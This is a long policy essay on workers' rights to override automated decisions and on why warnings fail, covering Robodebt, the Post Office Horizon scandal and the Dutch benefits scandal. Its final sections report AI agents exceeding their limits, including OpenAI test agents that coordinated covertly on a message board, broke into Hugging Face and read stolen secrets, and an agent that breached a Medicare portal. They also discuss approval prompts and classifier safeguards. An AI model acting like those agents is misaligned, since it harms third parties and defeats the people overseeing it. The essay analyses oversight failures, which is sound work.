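Senator Edward Markey's *Right to Override Act*, introduced in 2025 as S. 2997, would go well beyond AB 2575, but Congress has not passed it. It would apply to health professionals nationwide, including those who decide on coverage for a health plan. Case managers like Lynch would therefore have a much better claim to protection, provided they held a health-care licence, as an occupational therapist does.

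An employer would have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judged this appropriate for the patient and were acting within their scope of practice. The employer could not take adverse action against them for doing so. The definition of adverse action covers many of the milder penalties staff fear, including a poor appraisal, a more burdensome schedule, a missed promotion and a retaliatory investigation.

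The bill would also prohibit employers from sharing data about how often a particular professional follows or overrides the system, with exceptions for malpractice cases and for informing patients. The ban is meant to prevent the kind of monitoring that former naviHealth employees described. Its drawback is that the same data could help identify a nurse who overrides every alert out of habit, or the staff member who best recognizes a bad model's mistakes. The employer could still review the system's performance. Every quarter, a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would examine how the policy was working and suggest improvements.

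The protection covers overrides and does not mention reliance, so it avoids the problem in AB 2575 of making compliance safer at the same time. The bill's sections on overrides and retaliation do not address the superseding-cause defence, so a nurse who followed a wrong output might still be blamed in court.

### Who judges the override

A worker who claims protection usually has to show that her decision was defensible, and someone competent has to assess it. Newsom's second objection to AB 2575 raises a real problem. A hospital accused of retaliation would probably reply that it had disciplined the nurse for poor care, not for the override. The Labor Commissioner, whose office mostly handles disputes about wages and working conditions, would then have to decide whether skipping a test met the standard of care.

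This problem has workable solutions. Courts regularly decide medical questions with the help of expert witnesses, and a bill could let the Commissioner ask the relevant licensing board for an opinion. In Texas, a nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can ask a committee of her peers to review it, and her employer may not punish her for asking. The committee normally has 14 days to answer. She may carry out the assignment in the meantime without risking discipline from the nursing board, so the procedure protects her licence better than it protects the patient.

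The federal bill largely avoids the question by relying on the professional's own judgement at the time. An investigator would need to establish that she honestly thought the override was appropriate and was acting within her scope of practice. This test is easier to apply than the reasonable-person test in the regulation on dangerous work, but it gives more protection to a clinician who is confident but mistaken.

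### What the worker has to prove

The burden of proof often decides the outcome when an employer has mixed reasons, as employers usually do.

| Law | Who handles a complaint about reprisal | What must the evidence show? |
|---|---|---|
| US dangerous-work rule | The Labor Department, which can sue in federal court | The employer would not have punished her if she hadn't refused |
| Ontario's safety act | The Ontario Labour Relations Board | The employer must prove that it did not retaliate |
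| AB 2575 (vetoed) | California's Labor Commissioner | The override was the sole reason |
| Right to Override Act (not enacted) | The Labor Department or a federal court | For complaints to the department, the override contributed, unless the employer clearly would have done the same anyway |

Suppose a hospital fires a nurse who overrode an alert and also filed her notes late. The evidence suggests that both played a part, with a 60% chance that the hospital would have fired her for the notes alone. Under AB 2575 she loses, because the override was not the sole reason. Under the dangerous-work rule's test she also loses, because the hospital would more likely than not have fired her anyway. Under the federal bill she wins, because the override contributed to her dismissal and the hospital must then show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have fired her regardless. Courts give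 no fixed number for that standard, but lawyers sometimes put it at around 75%, and 60% falls short of that.

The bill borrows this test from a law for airline whistleblowers and applies it to complaints made to the Labor Department. The provision on private lawsuits does not repeat it, so a nurse who went straight to court might face a heavier burden.

### How long a remedy takes

Deemer and Cornwell refused to step onto the screen in July 1974, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulation in February 1980. The dispute was over six hours' pay and two reprimands. Later workers did not have to prove that the regulation was valid, but they still depend on the Labor Department because only the department can sue on their behalf. A worker has 30 days to complain, and the department is supposed to reach a decision within 90 days but often takes longer.

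A slow and uncertain remedy does little to change whether a worker refuses in the first place. In the earlier example, a sanction of 20 meant that a clerk would refuse only if she was more than 77% sure that an output was wrong. Suppose a new law gives her an even chance of winning her case and recovering 80% of what she lost. The expected sanction falls from 20 to 12, and she now refuses only if she is more than 68% sure. Her employer would still not hear about many outputs that are probably wrong.

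Larger awards would reduce the expected sanction further. The federal bill allows up to three times a worker's actual damages, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful reprisal over an override. But a fired nurse can't pay her rent for two years with damages she might win later. The bill's provision for temporary reinstatement would probably help her more, because a court could order the hospital to take her back while the case was pending. Her colleagues would then see her at work, instead of hearing that she had been fired over an alert and was suing.

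## Why do warnings from the front line fail after they are raised?

A law can keep a worker in her job after she objects to an automated output, but it can't make anyone act on the objection. The person who receives her warning may have a reason to keep the system running, or may see only her one case. He may trust the system more than he trusts her, or he may be free to ignore her.

Three public bodies carried on for years after receiving accurate warnings that they were demanding money from people who didn't owe it, or had treated people unlawfully: the Australian welfare department that ran Robodebt, the British Post Office, which used the Horizon accounting system, and the Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefit.

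### How Robodebt produced false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, used the Robodebt system to find people who had earned more than they declared. It relied on the income that employers reported to the tax office, usually as one figure for a whole year. But entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

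Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, correctly declares nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. These rates are invented, but the method is the one the department used. Averaging gives her an income of

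$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

and on that income her benefit would have been

$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The system therefore counts $450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,850, and the 10% penalty that the department routinely added brings the total to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight and declared none of it would have the same annual income. If he drew benefit for the same 13 fortnights, he would get the same bill, which would be correct except for the penalty. The annual figure is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. According to the University of Sydney (2023), the department's own data showed that only 7% of its clients had stable earnings from one fortnight to the next.

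Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little work from officers as possible. Recipients had to disprove the department's averaged income figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. If they didn't reply, the department used the average, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

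The system also made simpler mistakes. It sometimes failed to match an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice, as the benefits clerk found in the opening example.

### What compliance officers were told to do

Senior managers of the Robodebt scheme measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A compliance officer who worked on the scheme in 2015 told the commission, under a pseudonym, that his workplace was obsessed with performance targets and that staff who raised concerns were in effect told to be quiet.

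The department also limited what officers could learn about a case. It left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online, and it told officers to send people to the website. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist about the system's errors. According to a summary of the worker's allegations, officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied. A welfare rights service told a later inquiry that staff could not override the automated process for a client with a brain injury (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022).

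If these accounts are right, the EDPS overstated what Robodebt's staff could do when it wrote that they could in theory have overridden the debts. An officer who is not allowed to open the old payslips has no good way of knowing which debts to override.

### Colleen Taylor's emails

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to the department's Compliance Help Desk, the people she was supposed to warn. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her complaint that officers were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called a fraudulent act.

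Her warning came in time to prevent most of the harm. The department did not fully launch the online system until September 2016, when it began sending 20,000 letters a week. She also described a fault in the method, so nobody needed hundreds of complaints to see that it would affect other people.

In February 2017 Taylor emailed Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official, because she was worried that Campbell was being misled. She told Campbell that the way officers assessed income and calculated debts had changed dramatically in 18 months. At the time, the department and its ministers were saying publicly that nothing had changed. Taylor had good reason to suspect that bad news wasn't reaching senior officials, since the 2016 briefings to the minister left out the staff's concerns.

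The Canberra Times reported that Taylor's warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017. The scheme continued for more than two years after she left. Protection from dismissal would not have made her warnings more effective, because she kept her job until she chose to leave.

Other staff were more frightened. Macdonald notes that anonymous public servants told the commission they had felt silenced, and that some left the service. Johnson (2023) reports that staff who sent late submissions in 2023 still refused to be named for fear of repercussions. Some claimed their bosses had known the scheme was illegal, but they wrote after the government had conceded that it was, so they may have overestimated in hindsight how much their managers knew.

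The worker who spoke to the journalist got a quicker response than Taylor. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, but none of them addressed incorrect debts. The department's media statement dismissed the claims as incorrect, even though the department had recognised that it needed a manual check. The commission treated that check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The warnings may therefore have helped a little, but averaging continued.

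### Better-placed critics also failed

Officials with far more authority than Taylor had objected before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, who headed the relevant policy branch at the Department of Social Services, wrote that averaging did not comply with the law. The department's lawyers raised the same doubt. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that officials would keep assessing income the same way.

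The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing that proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found on the balance of probabilities that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not think it had enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Campbell, of corruption. Wilson had emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015, so a person who raises a warning can later help to suppress it.

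The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report against critics. If an officer had taken her evidence to him at the time, it would have competed with the false account that two departments were giving him.

People who challenged their debts before a tribunal sometimes won because averaging could not prove what they had earned. The University of Sydney counts 220 tribunal findings that the method was illegal. The department corrected debts when the tribunal told it to, but it did not appeal or change the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next person with the same problem usually had to start from scratch.

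In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November, almost four years after Taylor first wrote. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion.

Few officials were punished. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 current and former officials breached the public service's code 97 times. The law allowed no sanctions against people who had left the public service, so only the four who still worked there received them, ranging from reprimands to demotions. According to The New Daily (2024), Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including one for her inadequate response to whistleblowers' complaints.

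### What a subpostmaster could do about a shortfall

Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, who are usually self-employed. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in *Bates v Post Office*, describes the claimants as people who had contracted with the Post Office to run branches. Like frontline staff, they used a system they did not manage and whose rules they did not set. Because most were not employees, they could not rely on unfair dismissal law. Many had also put their savings into the shop attached to the branch, and a dispute about the accounts was also about whether they owed the Post Office money.

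The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the screen showed a shortfall.

A subpostmaster had to complete a statement of accounts at the end of each trading period before starting the next. *Post Office Group Litigation* (Fraser, 2019) explains that Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. She could pay it with her own money or, if it was large enough, "settle centrally", which moved the amount to an account the Post Office could collect from. If she disagreed with the figure, she still had to choose one of these and then phone the helpline. Horizon showed the sum as settled, and her objection was in the helpline's call log. If she entered cash she didn't have so that the accounts would balance, she risked prosecution for false accounting.

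Helpline staff could log the problem and suggest another count, but often could not explain it. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, has said that when she followed the helpline's instructions, a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled on the screen. She was told that nobody else was having such problems, and many other subpostmasters say they were told the same. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

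Pamela Stubbs, one of the lead claimants, also phoned the helpline many times and kept her own paper records to work out where the money was going. Fraser found her careful and honest. Some Post Office staff had tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu, the company that built and maintained Horizon. The Post Office called none of those staff as witnesses, so the court couldn't establish how much they knew about similar cases elsewhere.

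### Who paid while the dispute continued

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded payment for shortfalls it could not explain. It took money from subpostmasters' pay, suspended them and ended their contracts, and between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people. The Post Office's hold rule, as the earlier section on timing uses the term, was to proceed, so the subpostmaster owed the money unless somebody found the fault.

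She was badly placed to find it. She could count the banknotes in her safe, but she could not inspect the software or compare her branch with others.

In 2000, the subpostmaster Alan Bates noticed an unexplained shortfall of more than £1,000, Computer Weekly reported. He disputed it, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. He then spent years finding others with the same problem. By the time of the trials there were 555 claimants, according to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*.

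In March 2019 Fraser ruled that, under the contracts, the Post Office had to cooperate in looking for the cause of a shortfall, and could not recover the money until it had established a genuine loss and investigated fairly. His second ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), found in December that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office had agreed a settlement with the claimants five days earlier, on 11 December (Post Office, 2019), nineteen years after Bates's first shortfall.

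The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams concluded, in the first volume of its report (July 2025), that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office had nonetheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

The Dutch warning came from Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the part of the tax authority that paid childcare benefit. She was not frontline staff in the sense used here, but her case is useful because she had the expertise and the access to managers that frontline staff usually lack.

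Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It used software to score applications by risk and send the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Its fraud team also investigated childcare agencies and the families who used them. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefit of about 300 families because they used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, a case known internally as CAF 11.

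In March 2017, after the country's highest administrative court had ruled for a parent in the case, Palmen wrote a memo to her managers. She concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards these families and advised it to compensate them.

The authority did not follow her advice. In November 2019 an outside committee recommended compensation for the CAF 11 families, more than two and a half years after Palmen had. Her memo became public in October 2020, and a parliamentary committee questioned her about it the following month. The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then it was clear that the authority had wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters. In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating them.

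Her memo did not describe a software error. A fraud team's investigation had brought the families in CAF 11 to the authority's attention. Officials applied the harshest rule, repayment of the full amount, and the courts upheld it until October 2019. The case is evidence of how managers respond to an unwelcome warning, but only weak evidence about automation.

### What three failures can show

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often escalation works. Suppose staff in many organisations raise 1,000 accurate warnings. Managers act on 900 and ignore 100, and five of the ignored warnings each lead to a public inquiry. All five inquiries will find that managers ignored a warning, although they acted on 90% of the warnings.

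Inquiries also examine warnings after it is clear which ones were right. Campbell's inbox presumably contained complaints that were mistaken or trivial, and in February 2017 someone had to distinguish Taylor's from those. That difficulty is a weaker excuse for Robodebt than for most failures, because by then newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts.

A feature that seems to explain these failures may be just as common in organisations where warnings succeed. For example, most banks' helplines also take complaints one at a time, and most banks have not had a failure like Horizon. The three cases can still show how a warning gets lost, and they can show that some explanations are incomplete.

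### The recipient is responsible for the target

A manager who has promised savings from a system has to give some of them up if he accepts that the system is wrong. In Robodebt, for example, the 2015 budget package was expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from matching income data, and senior managers were under intense pressure to deliver. An official who accepted Taylor's point would have had to tell a minister that much of the savings did not exist. Officials who had objected told the Public Service Commission's taskforce that colleagues saw criticism as delaying what the government wanted.

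naviHealth's case managers also took their requests for more days to a company that wanted shorter stays. At the Post Office the conflict was more direct, because the organisation that judged a disputed shortfall was also the one that would receive the money. In the Netherlands, accepting the memo meant admitting that the managers' own department had wronged 300 families and then paying them.

But the person who first receives a warning may have no such interest. A helpline adviser gained nothing when Jo Hamilton paid a shortfall. Australia's tax office, which supplied the data for Robodebt, was not responsible for the scheme's savings. In July 2017 one of its senior directors wrote to Human Services asking for an assurance about how the data would be used, and told the department to "cease and desist" if it would not discuss the matter urgently. The scheme ran for another two years. Even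 a warning from someone who is independent and controls something the system can't run without can fail if that person doesn't follow through.

### Staff handle complaints one by one

A fault that affects many people can look like bad luck or carelessness when each complaint goes to a different person. Suppose that in an average month, 120 branches using Horizon call about unexplained shortfalls, all caused by ordinary mistakes, and that 60 advisers take two calls each. If a software fault adds 30 calls, the average rises to 2.5 per adviser, which an adviser is unlikely to notice.

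Anyone who counted all the calls would see 150 instead of 120. If the calls are independent, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about √120, or 11, so 30 extra calls are 2.7 standard deviations above normal. That would happen by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. Added together, the calls are enough to justify an investigation, even though each adviser's share is worthless as evidence. These figures are invented, and a real fault might affect too few branches to stand out in the total. Somebody would then have to review the calls to notice what they had in common.

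Each tribunal ruling in a Robodebt case corrected one person's debt, and because the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, outsiders could not easily count them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention.

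The explanation works less well for warnings from people inside these organisations. Fujitsu kept records of known errors in Horizon, and some of them already connected problems at several branches. The department's lawyers had doubts about averaging before the first Robodebt letter went out. Taylor described a general fault, and Palmen's memo dealt with about 300 families together. Adding up complaints helps an organisation that doesn't know it has a problem much more than one that has already been told.

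### The system is presumed right

In these cases, the person with the least information usually had to prove the organisation wrong. Robodebt treated averaged income as correct unless the recipient could produce old payslips. The Post Office treated Horizon's figure as correct unless the subpostmaster could explain the shortfall. English criminal courts reinforced this by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which Fujitsu held.

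This presumption also changes how managers see the person who complains. If Horizon can't be wrong, a subpostmaster who keeps phoning about shortfalls is either careless or a thief. Repeated calls that should have counted as evidence against the software could therefore make the caller look worse.

A presumption of this kind explains the behaviour of people who believed in the system, but not that of officials who had read the legal objections to averaging and kept them from the Ombudsman. Those officials already knew about the objections, so another accurate warning from a compliance officer would probably have changed nothing.

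It also doesn't fit the Dutch memo very well. The authority did presume that the parents had done something wrong, but Palmen was not asking anyone to doubt a computer. She could rely on a court ruling, about the strongest evidence a legal adviser can offer, and her managers still did not act.

### Nobody has to reply

Knight Capital's 97 emails went to staff who were not expected to treat them as alerts. Taylor and Palmen wrote to people who could have acted, but those people could leave the system running without having to justify it. Legal advice on Robodebt shows how easy this can be. In August 2018, outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible. The Department of Social Services never asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for another 15 months.

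Silence alone is a less convincing explanation for why warnings fail. The helpline answered subpostmasters' calls, the tribunal's orders got a response each time, and Tudge replied to the Centrelink worker's allegations within 15 minutes. A rule requiring an answer to every warning within a week might have produced good response statistics, but it would have caught none of these failures.

Nobody had a duty to decide whether the warning was true. Such a duty would have required the helpline to find the cause of the shortfall or pass the case to somebody who could, and not to collect the money in the meantime. Fraser's reading of the contracts came close to requiring this. The Royal Commission recommended that managers at Services Australia have constructive processes to review staff feedback and respond to it. This goes further than acknowledging a warning, but it does not specify who should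 decide whether the warning is true.

Its recommendation on legal advice is stricter. Social Services should either obtain the final version within three months of receiving a draft, or record its decision not to and the reasons. An official determined to keep averaging could still have given a bad reason, but he would have had to sign it, and the Ombudsman could have asked to see it. Under a similar rule, a manager at the Dutch tax authority would have had until June 2017 to explain in writing why 300 families should not be compensated.

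## How do these routes work at AI developers and where staff supervise AI agents?

Companies that build AI systems depend on frontline staff as much as a benefits office does. Evaluators test new models, on-call engineers respond to alarms when a test goes wrong, and abuse reviewers read conversations that software has flagged as dangerous. Some of these staff are contractors. At other companies, more and more employees supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using websites. A programmer who lets an agent work on her employer's software has to decide which steps to allow. The agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, and some, such as deleting a database, take effect at once.

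### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person allow or reject an agent's next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked for approval by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The agent waits for the user's answer, and the user can refuse without anyone's permission. Formally, this is a better right of refusal than the Polish counsellors or the Home Office's caseworkers had.

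Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve just as many, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Finding out whether they catch dangerous commands requires deliberately planting some among the prompts.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

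Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". A programmer who gets 200 prompts a day and gives each one 30 seconds would spend 100 minutes reading them, nearly all of it on harmless commands. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

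Anthropic's response was to ask people less often. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a second program, a classifier, judges each action before it happens. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

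| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped on its own, so adding a prompt to the classifier would have added almost nothing for testers like these.

The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. Anthropic makes the product, and customers get more out of it when it interrupts them less. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic's announcement also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

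Anthropic also looked at sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

When the classifier blocks a step in auto mode, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. The classifier is designed never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

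People also seem to think harder about larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some presumably just want a different feature, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But a programmer knows what she asked for, and checking a plan against that is often easier than working out what a long command will do.

An employee may not get to choose how much of an AI agent's work she reviews. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and an administrator can also turn the mode off for everyone. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, a change that will reach many people who have never read a command.

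### The first signs of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes what OpenAI staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
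|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and tightened controls, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
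| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | Responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials | They told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |

The intrusion itself, from 11 to 13 July, is missing from the table because OpenAI did not notice it at the time.

The clearest early sign was the message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another in a shared service. The internal team saw this in late May, and the responders saw it on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw it in May told anyone.

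The on-call staff's advice on 27 June is more defensible than it looks. They were watching a test designed to make models hack, so they could easily have taken a hacking alarm as a sign that the test was working as intended. It is also unclear whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending such activity, which suggests that staff may not have been sure either.

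Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in early July, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the evaluations restarted. The staff who fixed the service had not understood the agents' behaviour, so they restarted the evaluations without removing the main danger. Stopping on 27 June would have helped only if somebody had used the time to find out what the agents were doing.

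On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had notified law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI disclosed its involvement to Hugging Face on 20 July and to the public a day later.

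OpenAI has since changed its rule on when staff should pause a run. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour, and to page them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas previously a run could continue while they were unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

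The new rule depends on what staff count as a false alarm. On 27 June the responders knew the activity was real and which test it came from. If they had been allowed to dismiss the alert because hacking was the purpose of the test, they could have followed the new rule and still let the run continue. OpenAI says it is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board.

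Almost everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. An outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on the agents and on events up to 13 July, before OpenAI discovered what had happened. Investigators may produce more evidence about the staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

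### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for almost two months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November 2026. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

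OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The run had ended in June, so it was too late to stop it. But Services Australia, the agency that operates the portal, could still close the gap before someone else used it, if it knew the gap existed. OpenAI emailed the agency at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team knew about it.

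OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and began to test the claim the following Monday. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email was sent. Services Australia was slow, but OpenAI was also at fault for using an address meant for ordinary bug reports.

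Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. According to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, he said the company had treated the notice as a technical matter and should have contacted government officials directly.

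A company can reasonably wait a short time for more facts, since reporting every suspicion will worry people needlessly and may lead to retractions. But a first notice doesn't have to be complete. A two-line message in August saying that an agent appeared to have entered the portal would have let Services Australia start its own checks four weeks earlier.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately from now on and is reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. A legal deadline would help an employee who thinks her company should disclose an incident, because she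 could point to the deadline instead of arguing with her managers about whether they knew enough to disclose it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse reviewers looked at the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia. An automated system had flagged her conversations for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in WXXI News' *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

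According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in February 2026. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself.

Lawyers for the victims allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team decided that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to the complaints filed on 2 September, the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane and responsible for public relations and policy, overruled the recommendation in order to protect the company's image.

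OpenAI denies the second part. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him, and said political and public-relations factors played no role. In the remarks quoted by WXXI News and in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), he did not say whether the reviewers had recommended a referral, or who made the decision if Lehane didn't. No court has yet tested the inside account, much of which comes from employees who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Știrile ProTV's *ChatGPT, chemat în judecată de familiile victimelor atacului armat din Canada*.

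If the reviewers did recommend a referral, their escalation partly worked, because somebody with authority considered it in time and deactivated the account. But deactivating an account does much more to protect the company's service than to protect the people a user may be planning to shoot. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote there, and the second account went unnoticed for months.

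Even a small chance of a massacre can justify a warning, though there is a good case against reporting every alarming conversation. Many people write violent fiction or make angry threats they would never carry out, and a police visit to a harmless person can go badly wrong. If failing to report a real attacker is 1,000 times worse than reporting a harmless person, then by the same reasoning as for the disputed debt letter, the company should report anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. Most of the people it reported would be harmless. A company might reasonably set a higher threshold to protect its users' privacy, but a threat that trained reviewers had judged credible would presumably still exceed it.

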